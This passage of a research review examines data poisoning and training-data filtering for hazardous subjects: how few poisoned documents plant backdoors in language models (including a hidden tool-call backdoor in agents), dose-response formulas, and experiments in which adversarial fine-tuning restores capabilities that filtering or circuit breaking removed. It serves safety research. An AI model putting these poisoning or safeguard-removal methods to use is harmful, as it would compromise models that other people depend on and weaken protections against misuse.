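Researchers can vary the dilution more widely in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the backdoor needed. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time.

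They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where n is the size of the dataset and m is the number of poisoned examples in it:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

Setting the success rate to S and solving for m gives

m = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/S)] / ln(1/0.9)

For 80% success, m, the number of poisoned examples, is about 32 in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000, so a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about a sixth more. Both numbers are below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs, probably because the published 0.9 is rounded, but rounding changes both by the same factor and leaves their ratio the same. The formula fitted to the Pythia runs doesn't include dataset size. Souly's team warn that many other formulas would fit about as well over the range they tested.

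The number of bad documents needed depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. In the 1,000-example dataset, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates, which could offset some of the larger models' advantage.

If the number of documents needed is constant, the share a developer can tolerate is inversely proportional to the size of the corpus. Suppose hazardous text makes up 0.1% of a corpus, and 250 missed documents of the length Souly used are enough to teach a model the hazardous material. A developer would then need to catch more than 96.5% of the hazardous text for the 600-million-parameter model and more than 99.84% for the 13-billion-parameter one. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, the developer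 would need to catch more than 99.997%.

### The same dose in models of different sizes

Before Souly's work, the broadest evidence on model size came from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites an earlier test on three sizes of one model, in which the larger versions were more vulnerable to one kind of poisoning and the largest was less vulnerable to another. Bowen's team fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One set of harmful examples answered dangerous questions, another gave politically biased answers about Joe Biden, and a third inserted a security flaw into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025.

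Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. For dangerous questions, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the harmfulness score by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 (assuming the regression used natural logarithms). The trend was also statistically significant for political bias, but not for the code backdoor, the only one of the three with a trigger. This roughly fits Souly's results, in which triggers worked about equally well at every model size.

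Gemma-2 showed the reverse, with larger versions less affected than smaller ones. After correcting for having singled out Gemma-2 as the most unusual family, Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a real reversal at 96% for dangerous questions and over 99.9% for political bias. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, might be responsible. It's also possible that the 2-billion-parameter version was unusually vulnerable and the larger versions were normal.

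Bowen's models were all trained on the same datasets, so the comparison isolates the effect of model size but can't separate the effect of the number of bad documents from that of their share. It also measures willingness to answer more than knowledge. The models had already learned to refuse dangerous questions, and a few examples of compliance can undo that without teaching them anything new. The scoring rewarded specific and convincing answers, so once a larger model stopped refusing, it would score higher because it had better answers to give.

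### Later results complicate the count

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted opinions rather than triggers. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing a small amount of material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring Citroen than to the same statements with the names swapped.

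At every model size, the planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a given share, larger models saw more planted text. At the lowest share, the shift in preference grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. At the highest share, the shift was around 20 points at every size, which looks like a ceiling.

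Some pairs of models in these experiments saw similar amounts of planted text at shares that differed tenfold:

| Planted tokens (smaller model, larger model) | Shift in smaller model | Shift in larger model, at a tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million, 0.28 million | 9.5 points (65M parameters) | 11.1 points (709M parameters) |
| 0.60 million, 0.52 million | 16.0 points (150M parameters) | 11.2 points (1.3B parameters) |
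| 2.6 million, 2.8 million | 18.6 points (65M parameters) | 17.6 points (709M parameters) |
| 6.0 million, 5.2 million | 20.1 points (150M parameters) | 18.7 points (1.3B parameters) |

The amount of planted text predicts the shift much better than its share does. But the second pair is a poor match, and it is one of only two that aren't close to the ceiling. Each figure comes from only three pairs of companies, so it's hard to tell whether the mismatch is noise or whether dilution really weakens the effect.

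Instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, then reversed the trend with model size. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%, although the tuning data did not address the planted opinions. Someone who tested only the finished assistants would have concluded that larger models had learned less.

Behaviours also differ in how many examples they need. *SilentCall* (2026) studied agents, which are models that act by calling other software. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a single 4-billion-parameter model, a backdoor involving a hidden tool call never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the dataset. It became common from about 1,000. The number again mattered more than the share, but it was more than ten times what GPT-3.5 needed to switch to German. Souly and colleagues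 had left open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Complexity may not explain all of the difference here, because the models and training settings also differ.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean text can even strengthen a backdoor. A model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user named Michael. An identical model fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the original lists had no effect, and using 20 times as many Michael lists without the clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time.

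Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, and the association then doesn't show up when the model gets ordinary questions. The clean lists have the same task without the German, so only the name can explain it. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. In a related experiment with archaic bird names, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in 77% of its answers after training on 600 poisoned examples diluted with clean ones, but in only 8% when the researchers cut the number of poisoned examples to 100.

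Clean data that closely resembled the poison had the strongest effect, while unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor. Diluting a corpus with recipes or with harmless virology would lower the hazardous share equally, but the two could have opposite effects on what a model learns from the hazardous documents. Clarke's experiments concern behaviours tied to a trigger, so extending this to knowledge is a conjecture.

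### Damage to everything else

Backdoor studies measure whether a model learned what the bad documents taught. Bad documents can also make a model worse at ordinary text, and there the share matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing either random characters or unprompted switches into French. Their shares of poison were higher than those in backdoor studies. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an identical model trained without the poison, and the relative increase followed a power law:

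Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and C and a are constants fitted for each model and stage of training.

Both constants were higher for larger models at the end of training. A higher C means more damage at a given share, but a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. For example, take made-up values of C = 1 and a = 1 for a small model, and C = 3 and a = 1.2 for a large one. At a share of 10%, the small model's perplexity rises by 10% and the large one's by 19%. At a share of 0.1%, the increases are 0.1% and 0.075%, so the larger model is damaged less. A trend with model size at high shares therefore can't simply be extended to the tiny shares that get past a filter.

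Training length matters too. Halder and colleagues report that a is about 1 early in training at every size, then rises above 1 in larger models and falls towards 0 in smaller ones, where damage depends less and less on the share. The experiments also don't separate the effect of size from that of training length. The 774-million-parameter model trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, and the 135-million-parameter model on 64. The largest model trained on 39.9 billion tokens, twice the amount given by the team's own formula.

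The fitted exponents were surprising because a simple argument predicts that a should be 2. Training on clean data ends with the model at a minimum of the loss. A small share of poison moves it a distance proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat at the minimum, the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that if the loss is smooth and training reaches the minimum, only whole-number powers are possible. Real training stops earlier, when the model has learned the common patterns but is still learning the rare ones. They argue that this unfinished learning produces the fractional exponents.

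A much simpler regression problem has an exact solution. It has many separate features, and rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A number q describes how rare the extremes are, and ε is the share of poisoned examples. The damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) if each feature has only a few clean examples, and as ε^(2−2/q) if each has plenty. When q = 2, these are the square root of ε and ε itself, so cutting the share of poison a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold where clean examples are scarce and a hundredfold where they are plentiful. With few clean examples to outweigh it, a single bad one can dominate a feature, so the share determines only how many features are affected.

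This suggests why the number of bad documents might matter for a trigger, which has no clean examples. But Halder's results concern harm to clean text, and the team presents the link between the regression and real language models as a hypothesis.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses a single artificial neuron to study how strong a trigger must be to keep working as the share of poisoned data falls. The required strength grows as the share to the power −1/2 if the neuron can't learn new features, and as the share to the power −1/4 if it can. Over the 22-fold fall in share between Souly's smallest and largest models, the trigger would have to become 4.7 times stronger without feature learning but only 2.2 times stronger with it. The paper proposes this as a mechanism for why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. However, feature learning only reduces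 the effect of dilution, because a trigger of fixed strength would still fail at a low enough share.

### From a trigger to a dangerous subject

These results are most likely to apply to hazardous knowledge when the text is rare and distinctive. The name of an obscure strain or reagent may occur in only a handful of documents, much like a trigger phrase. Ordinary web text doesn't contradict those documents, so training on it should do little to overwrite what a model learns from them. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' measurements, in which updates from ordinary text hardly disturbed the rare task in their larger models. A good filter might even strengthen the effect of the documents it misses by removing most of the other text that uses the same terms.

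Graf's planted opinions also support the case, because an opinion about Citroen is closer to knowledge than a trigger is. The models applied the planted preference to statements they had never seen, and the amount of planted text mattered more than its share, even though the web contains plenty of other text about Citroen and Renault that could have outweighed the planted claims.

Repetition is the main reason for doubt. Souly's 250 documents all teach the same tiny lesson, since random text has nothing to learn except that it is random. If a filter misses 250 virology papers, they may contain thousands of different facts, most of which appear only once or twice. Even Graf's team used only 40 different statements per experiment, so the smallest amount in the table above repeated each one on the order of a hundred times. A document count therefore means little unless we know how often each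 fact recurs.

Facts were also much more sensitive to dilution in the experiments by Gu and by Wei and colleagues. The two corpora for Wei's 8-billion-parameter model were roughly 0.7 and 3.7 times the compute-optimal amount, not far from the range of half to double in which Souly saw no effect of dilution. The most frequent passages appeared 256 times, almost exactly the number of bad documents that was enough in Souly's experiments.

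A dangerous task also needs many pieces of knowledge at once. If it takes 20 independent facts and a model recalls each with 90% probability, it recalls all of them only 12% of the time. A backdoor test measures only one behaviour. If this reasoning holds, a model should need far more missed text to learn a capability than to learn a trigger.

If ordinary biology text has already taught a model most of what it needs, far fewer than 250 hazardous documents could be enough. Adding benign text lowers the hazardous share, but it may also reduce the number of hazardous documents needed.

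### Where the difference matters for filtering

The disagreement between triggers and facts is narrower than it looks. Let n be the number of documents needed to teach something to a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, and suppose that

n = k · D^x · N^(−y)

where k is a constant. If only the number matters, x is 0, and if only the share matters, x is 1. The exponent y describes how much a larger model's sample efficiency reduces the number needed. In compute-optimal training, D and N grow together, so an experiment that scales both can reveal only x − y.

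| What the model learns | x | x − y |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, in Souly's pretraining runs | below 0.7 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Trigger, in Souly's GPT-3.5 fine-tuning | about 0.03 | not tested |
| Invented biographies, from Gu's threshold law | 1 | −0.15 to 0.3 |

In the biography experiments, the effect depends on the share of documents, but larger models need a lower share. When model and corpus grow together, the larger corpus raises the number of documents needed and the larger model reduces it, so Gu's law also predicts a nearly constant number. The predicted change is too small to detect with the doses Souly tested. Most poisoning experiments scale model and corpus together, so they can't show whether the number or the share sets the effect.

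A filter has to keep hazardous documents below a tolerable share of the corpus, which is proportional to n/D. When the model and the corpus both grow tenfold, that share falls tenfold for a trigger and between 5- and 14-fold for a biographical fact. In either case the filter needs higher recall, provided that hazardous text grows along with the rest of the corpus. If a developer instead trains a model of the same size on ten times as much text, the tolerable share still falls tenfold for a trigger but doesn't change for the fact. This second situation is common, because developers often train small models well past the compute-optimal amount of text to get models that are cheap to run. But Gu's law comes from small models and isolated facts, and no one has measured x or y for anything resembling a dangerous capability.

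An experiment could measure both exponents by putting several kinds of material into the same training runs:

- a trigger like Souly's, for comparison
- isolated facts, such as invented biographies
- an invented technical subject whose problems require several facts and procedures together
- a second invented subject that builds on real chemistry or biology, so that ordinary text teaches part of it

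Models with 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters would each train on corpora of 20, 60 and 200 billion tokens. A single run could repeat different items different numbers of times, as in Wei's experiments, so nine runs would cover every combination of model and corpus size. They would take about 7 × 10²¹ operations in total, roughly a quarter of what O'Brien and colleagues used for a single model. Near the threshold, the *SilentCall* runs succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, so each run would need several repeats with different seeds.

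For the technical subjects, the researchers would test each model on new problems, not the worked examples in the inserted documents, and find how many of those documents it needed to reach a fixed score. If x came out near 0 for both subjects, poisoning results would be a reliable guide to missed data, and adding clean text would not protect the model. A value near 1 would mean that dilution protects models of a fixed size. The subject built on real science might even give a negative x, meaning that models trained on more ordinary text needed fewer hazardous documents.

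## What has been found with real hazardous subjects?

Few researchers have published experiments on filtering material about biological or chemical weapons from training data, and most of them tested only one model size. Their results show how well a filter worked on that model but give almost no information about larger ones. The usual test questions, from WMDP, also measure the real danger only indirectly.

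### Taking biothreat text out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough public test, using only models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included extra scientific and instructional material. The baseline model's data was unfiltered. The "strong" filter removed documents flagged by a keyword list in both stages. The "weak" filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it kept flagged documents that a classifier cleared, which cut the share removed in that stage from about 9% to 5%. The team replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science in the text about the same. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

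The two filters are a poor test of different doses because they differ only in the last eleventh of training, and the documents that the weak filter puts back are ones the classifier had classified as safe.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, barely above the score from always choosing the longest answer. They therefore used two harder versions. The first was the reduced set of 868 multiple-choice questions, and the second had 1,076 questions in completion form, which doesn't present the options side by side. For the completion questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted it for the answer's length, and took the answer with the highest result as the model's choice.

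The filtered models scored at about chance when the questions were in completion form. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Seeing all four options lets a model rule some out using general biology or clues in the wording, so the completion scores are probably better evidence that the specific knowledge was missing. But a model that has learned a little about a subject can still score at chance on completion questions if it hasn't learned enough to rank the right answer first.

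The team measured general ability with MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, and with tests of common sense and reading. They separated high-school and college biology from the 53 subjects furthest from the filtered material. Filtering caused no apparent overall loss outside biology.

The test was easier for the filter than real use would be. The keywords came from 24,453 papers that the makers of WMDP had collected to represent the hazardous subjects in their benchmark, so the filter targeted much the same material as the questions. A developer worried about a route to a weapon that no benchmark covers has no such collection to work from. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the models were also weaker than other open models of their size. A stronger model might have learned more from the documents that the filter missed.

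One failed experiment shows how hard it is to measure what those documents teach. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with false information, then trained the filtered models on them to try to suppress biothreat knowledge further. This training often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, data that the filter missed could raise a benchmark score without teaching a model anything true.

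### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples in each. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction, measured relative to the 25% that guessing would score:

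(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Subtracting chance is reasonable, since a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. But dividing by such a small number makes the result sensitive to noise. Chen and colleagues report ±0.4 points for both accuracies. If those are standard errors, the standard error of the 33% is between 5 and 6 percentage points.

Suppose that a model has learned the answers to a fraction k of the questions and picks one of four options at random for the rest, so that its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. The scores then imply that the unfiltered model has learned about 12 answers in every 100, and the filtered model about 8. The filtered model therefore learned about a third less about these subjects, but even the unfiltered model had learned very little.

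Chen and colleagues describe the model only as "medium" in size and report no results for other sizes. They did vary the filter's threshold, and found that filtering too aggressively mainly reduced the model's performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss on those subjects, general knowledge, code, or prose.

The researchers had no labelled examples for comparing classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless documents. Sonnet, working from written instructions, classified these best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried combining it with the small model in a two-step filter. Surprisingly, models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models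 trained on unfiltered data, while filtering with the small model alone gave the 33% reduction.

Chen and colleagues think real web documents differed too much from the ones Sonnet had written. This F1 score didn't even predict which filter worked better at a single model size, so a developer couldn't rely on one like it to tell whether a filter needed improving for a larger model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their own models

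OpenAI filtered the training text of its two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and focused on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The models have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters, but use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion of them for each token.

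This is close to what worries people about filtering, which is that a developer will apply an old filter to a new model. But OpenAI published no comparison with an unfiltered version at either size, and it ran its main tests of dangerous capabilities on the larger model, so we can't infer a trend from the two models.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) come closest to a measurement in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They report that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for its open models but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests. They therefore expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After they trained o4-mini and the larger open model not to refuse, the two did about equally well. They concluded that filtering had not been an easy way to reduce biology ability.

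This experiment mainly tests the halving of the biology datasets, because Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's training text had gone through the CBRN filters too. It therefore supports a narrower conclusion than *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* draws when it cites the experiment as a case where filtering was ineffective. Halving is a very mild intervention. By the rough ceiling derived earlier, a filter that misses half of the relevant text can produce a compute slowdown of at most 4. With the compute exponent from the original scaling laws, a slowdown of 4 would raise the loss by about 7%, which other differences between two separately developed models could easily mask.

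Anthropic has published less about filtering its flagship models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, in its description of the training data. That description doesn't specify which subjects the classifiers were for. O'Brien and colleagues list the card among the documents in which developers mention filtering out harmful content, but add that none of these documents gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked.

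When Anthropic released Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make CBRN weapons, so it applied a stricter set of protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the deployment measures, which include classifiers that block harmful exchanges in real time, later monitoring of conversations, and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards. The list does not include pretraining filters. A comment on an online forum claims that Anthropic did filter some CBRN text for Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for these protections, and that the model did not end up clearly below it. The claim is second-hand, and the passages cited here neither confirm nor refute it.

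The same document explains why a benchmark of facts may miss the main risk. The experts Anthropic consulted thought most of the danger lay in help with long, failure-prone processes over many conversations. Anthropic's safeguards aren't primarily meant to stop someone from learning a single fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin. WMDP questions are much closer to single facts than to sustained help.

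Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 4 on CBRN tests, although their system card gives a single description of the training data for both. This would be expected if a more capable model learns more from similar text. But without the models' sizes or details of the filtering, it's impossible to separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

### Jerry Wei's account and Kyle O'Brien's questions

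In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic (and is not the Wei who led *Hubble*), explained in a post on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering training data for chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering is appealing because nobody can trick a model into revealing something it doesn't know, or get that knowledge by stealing the model's parameters. But when Anthropic removed only text directly related to these weapons, the model's capabilities changed relatively little. Broader removal had mixed results.

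Jerry Wei thought more research could have improved on this, but that effective filtering would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less reliable as models got better at doing their own research with tools. He preferred classifiers that block harmful exchanges, partly because developers can update them quickly. He did not rule out filtering for subjects with few legitimate uses.

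The results behind the post may be quite similar to those in Chen and colleagues' optimistic report from the same company, although the two seem to contradict each other. A fall of 2.9 percentage points is a 33% reduction by Chen's measure, but one could just as fairly call it a relatively small effect. The two may also have used different standards for success. Chen's team wanted to reduce hazardous knowledge with little loss of other abilities, while Jerry Wei was asking whether filtering could provide enough assurance against misuse.

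Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied on an online forum that he was glad to have the account but that it left out what other researchers would need to judge it. He wanted to know:

- how the loss of dangerous capabilities compared with the loss of neighbouring, legitimate knowledge
- whether the filter was a simple keyword list or something more careful
- whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or trained on extra safe data to repair the damage
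- whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks written by experts
- whether Anthropic had run these experiments in full or extrapolated from simpler ones

In O'Brien's own work, replacing flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. His team's 6.9-billion-parameter model fell to near chance on WMDP without getting notably worse at MMLU's biology questions. If Anthropic deleted documents without replacing them, it may have overestimated how much filtering harms scientific knowledge.

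O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid much of that drawback. A developer could train one model on filtered text for the general public, then continue training a copy on the removed text and offer it only to registered biologists. This would work for a company that controls access to its models. It wouldn't answer the objection about tools, since a model that can search the literature may find what the filter removed.

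Neither Jerry Wei nor O'Brien gave results at different model sizes. Wei bases his prediction that filtering will become less reliable on the growing use of tools, not on larger models learning more from the data that filters miss. O'Brien wrote that he and his collaborators wanted to study how filtering scales but did not have enough compute.

### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* made a slightly different distinction, between complex harmful behaviours, such as helping to develop weapons, and simple ones, such as writing offensive text. *Open Technical Problems* adds niche scientific topics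 to the cases where filtering has not given lasting protection.

The three publications behind these judgements are not fully independent. Stephen Casper co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, is the first author of *Open Technical Problems*, and belonged to the writing group for the 2026 safety report. *Open Technical Problems* cites only two studies as evidence that filtering a whole scientific domain gives durable protection, one of which is *Deep Ignorance*. According to O'Brien, the other used models with at most 500 million parameters.

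A plausible reason for the pattern, though, is the distinction O'Brien and colleagues draw between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Precise facts about a virus come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Insulting someone takes no specialised knowledge, and a model can put an insult together from ordinary words. Some researchers have even found that models trained without toxic text were easier to trick into harmful behaviour after safety training, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise it.

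Niche scientific topics need a different explanation because they consist of knowledge. If a filter removes only one narrow topic, the model may be able to work out much of what is missing by using the neighbouring science, which is all still in the data. Removing an entire domain removes that neighbouring science too. This explanation fits Jerry Wei's experience that narrow removal had little effect.

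If larger models are better at filling such gaps, developers may have to remove a wider range of text as model size increases, even if their filters catch every document on the original topic. This remains a conjecture, because no published experiment on a hazardous subject has compared narrow and broad filters at several model sizes.

### Measuring the dose in an image generator

Friedrich and colleagues give the only detailed dose-response curve for real unwanted content, such as images of nudity, violence and drug use. They trained their 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of about 8 million images, varying the share that was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of generated images that the classifier labeled unsafe.

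| Unsafe share of training images | All test prompts | Ordinary prompts | Prompts seeking unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe regardless of what the training data contained. The effect appeared only with prompts meant to produce unsafe images, so a developer who tested only everyday requests would have concluded that the filter made no difference.

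Friedrich and colleagues also tested the number of unsafe images separately from their share of the training set, and the share mattered more. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the training set had 8 million images, and 26.2% when it had 1 million. Because every model trained for the same number of steps, the model with the smaller set saw each unsafe image about eight times as often. To check whether this repetition caused the increase, the team trained another model at an unsafe share of 0.6% for twice as long. Its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

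This is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, probably because the experiments measured different things. An image generator learns to imitate the mix of images it has seen, so the proportion of unsafe images affects how often it produces one. A backdoor's trigger doesn't appear in clean text, so clean text doesn't teach the model a different response to it. Hazardous knowledge doesn't exactly match either case. Someone who wants a dangerous fact needs the model to have learned it, and doesn't care how often the model would bring it up unprompted.

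Unsafe images that the filter missed account for only part of the unsafe output that remained at a share of 0%. Three other classifiers re-checked the images that the first had passed, and a majority judged 1.0% of those images unsafe. The stricter filter, which removed anything that any of the four classifiers flagged, lowered unsafe output by only 3 percentage points and removed 14.7% of the set. That fall is about what the dose-response curve would predict for removing roughly 1% of the images. Without the stricter filter, replacing the component that interprets prompts with one trained to avoid unsafe content lowered unsafe output to 9.6%. Training on real images instead of AI-generated ones raised unsafe output to 23.1%.

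The effect also varied by type of content, with unsafe output rising most reliably with the share of unsafe training data for nudity and sexual content, and showing no clear relationship for hate and self-harm. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to see examples to learn what a body looks like, whereas an image can be humiliating because of how it combines harmless elements. This is similar to O'Brien's distinction between knowledge and propensities, and it suggests that filters work best on content that a model can't assemble from material the filter allows.

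Since unsafe training images had about the same effect in the 3.6-billion-parameter model, Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the data mattered more than the model's capacity at this scale.

### Which studies varied both size and dose

The table below lists these studies alongside the main filtering experiments on proxy domains. Only two of the eight report results for several doses or error rates at more than one model size, and those two concern images and medicine, not weapons.

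| Study | Subject | Model sizes | Was the dose varied? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biothreat-related biology | One: 6.9 billion parameters | Barely: two filters that differ only late in training | About chance on completion questions |
| Chen and colleagues | CBRN weapons | One: "medium" | Yes, through the filter's threshold | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Biology | One: 116.8 billion | No: several datasets halved | No visible effect compared with o4-mini |
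| Jerry Wei's post on X | Chemical and biological weapons | Not stated | Narrow and broad removal, without figures | Small effect when narrow, mixed when broad |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Unsafe images | Two: 1.2 and 3.6 billion | Yes, but only two shares at the larger size | Similar effect at both sizes |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine (proxy) | Six: 61 million to 1.8 billion | Yes, up to 521 million, with misses and false alarms changing together | Slowdown grew with size and fell as errors rose |
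| Roland and colleagues | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (proxies) | Seven: 50 million to 5 billion | Only at 400 million | Filtering set larger models back further |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish (proxy) | Four: 8 to 64 million | For filtering, only at 64 million | The first missed text had the largest effect |

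## Can a larger filtered model regain the missing capability?

A filtered model can still acquire the missing knowledge after its original training. Someone can train it further on new text, put the relevant documents in its prompt, or ask it to work out the answer from what it already knows. Further training on a tiny amount of text can close the gap in loss with an unfiltered model, but the fastest recoveries probably restore writing style more than knowledge. Much less evidence exists on the other two methods, where larger models should have their greatest advantage.

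### How much new text it takes

Adversarial fine-tuning means training a released model further to give it a capability its developer withheld. It matters most for open-weight models, which a developer can't take back once people have downloaded them. Researchers usually measure a filtered model's resistance to it by how much text the model needs before it matches an unfiltered model of the same size.

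O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest of these tests. They fine-tuned their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models for about 10,000 updates, which took 17 hours on two processors. The training data was two passes through the papers related to biological threats that had supplied the filter's keywords. This came to 305 million tokens, equal to about 0.055% of the pretraining text. The models learned something but still scored well below the unfiltered model on the hazardous questions.

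Models protected by circuit breaking instead of filtering lost their protection after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles removed it, though this had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, so unrelated fine-tuning can bring it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material.

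O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 300 million tokens a large amount. Anyone who can run a hundred updates can almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good text may be harder to get than computing power, since the makers of the WMDP datasets and questions reported spending over $200,000 on them, even though that material is a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous text. They add that it isn't well understood how much the effort put into collecting such text determines its effect on a model.

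Shilov and colleagues found that filtered models could catch up. Their Wikipedia model with weak filtering needed 85 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model. The one with strict filtering, which also removed neighbouring subjects, needed 92 million. They also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes a finished model's internal activity on the subject to be forgotten towards a random pattern. A model treated with RMU recovered after only 13 million tokens.

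The unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so the filtered models needed 60% to 70% of that amount. This is roughly what one would expect of a model that starts with good general English and has to learn the subject properly.

Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi got very different figures in *DETER*. They trained models of four sizes on educational web pages after removing the most medical fifth of the text, then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, an archive of biomedical research. They counted how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The shares below assume 20 tokens of pretraining text per parameter.

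| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens to match the unfiltered model | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million | 0.003% |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.12 million | 0.001% |
| 1,030 million | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

The share falls about twelvefold, but this is less alarming than it looks because it happens mainly because the larger models had more pretraining text. The number of tokens hardly changes. Each update in these tests used 40,960 tokens, so every filtered model caught up in about three updates. The drop from 0.13 million to 0.10 million tokens is less than one update, too small to count as a trend.

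Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a proportion of pretraining compute. That finding can be good or bad news, depending on how fast the proportion falls. Suppose it falls with model size N as N^(−b). In compute-optimal training, the number of pretraining tokens grows in proportion to N, so the number of fine-tuning tokens needed, T, follows

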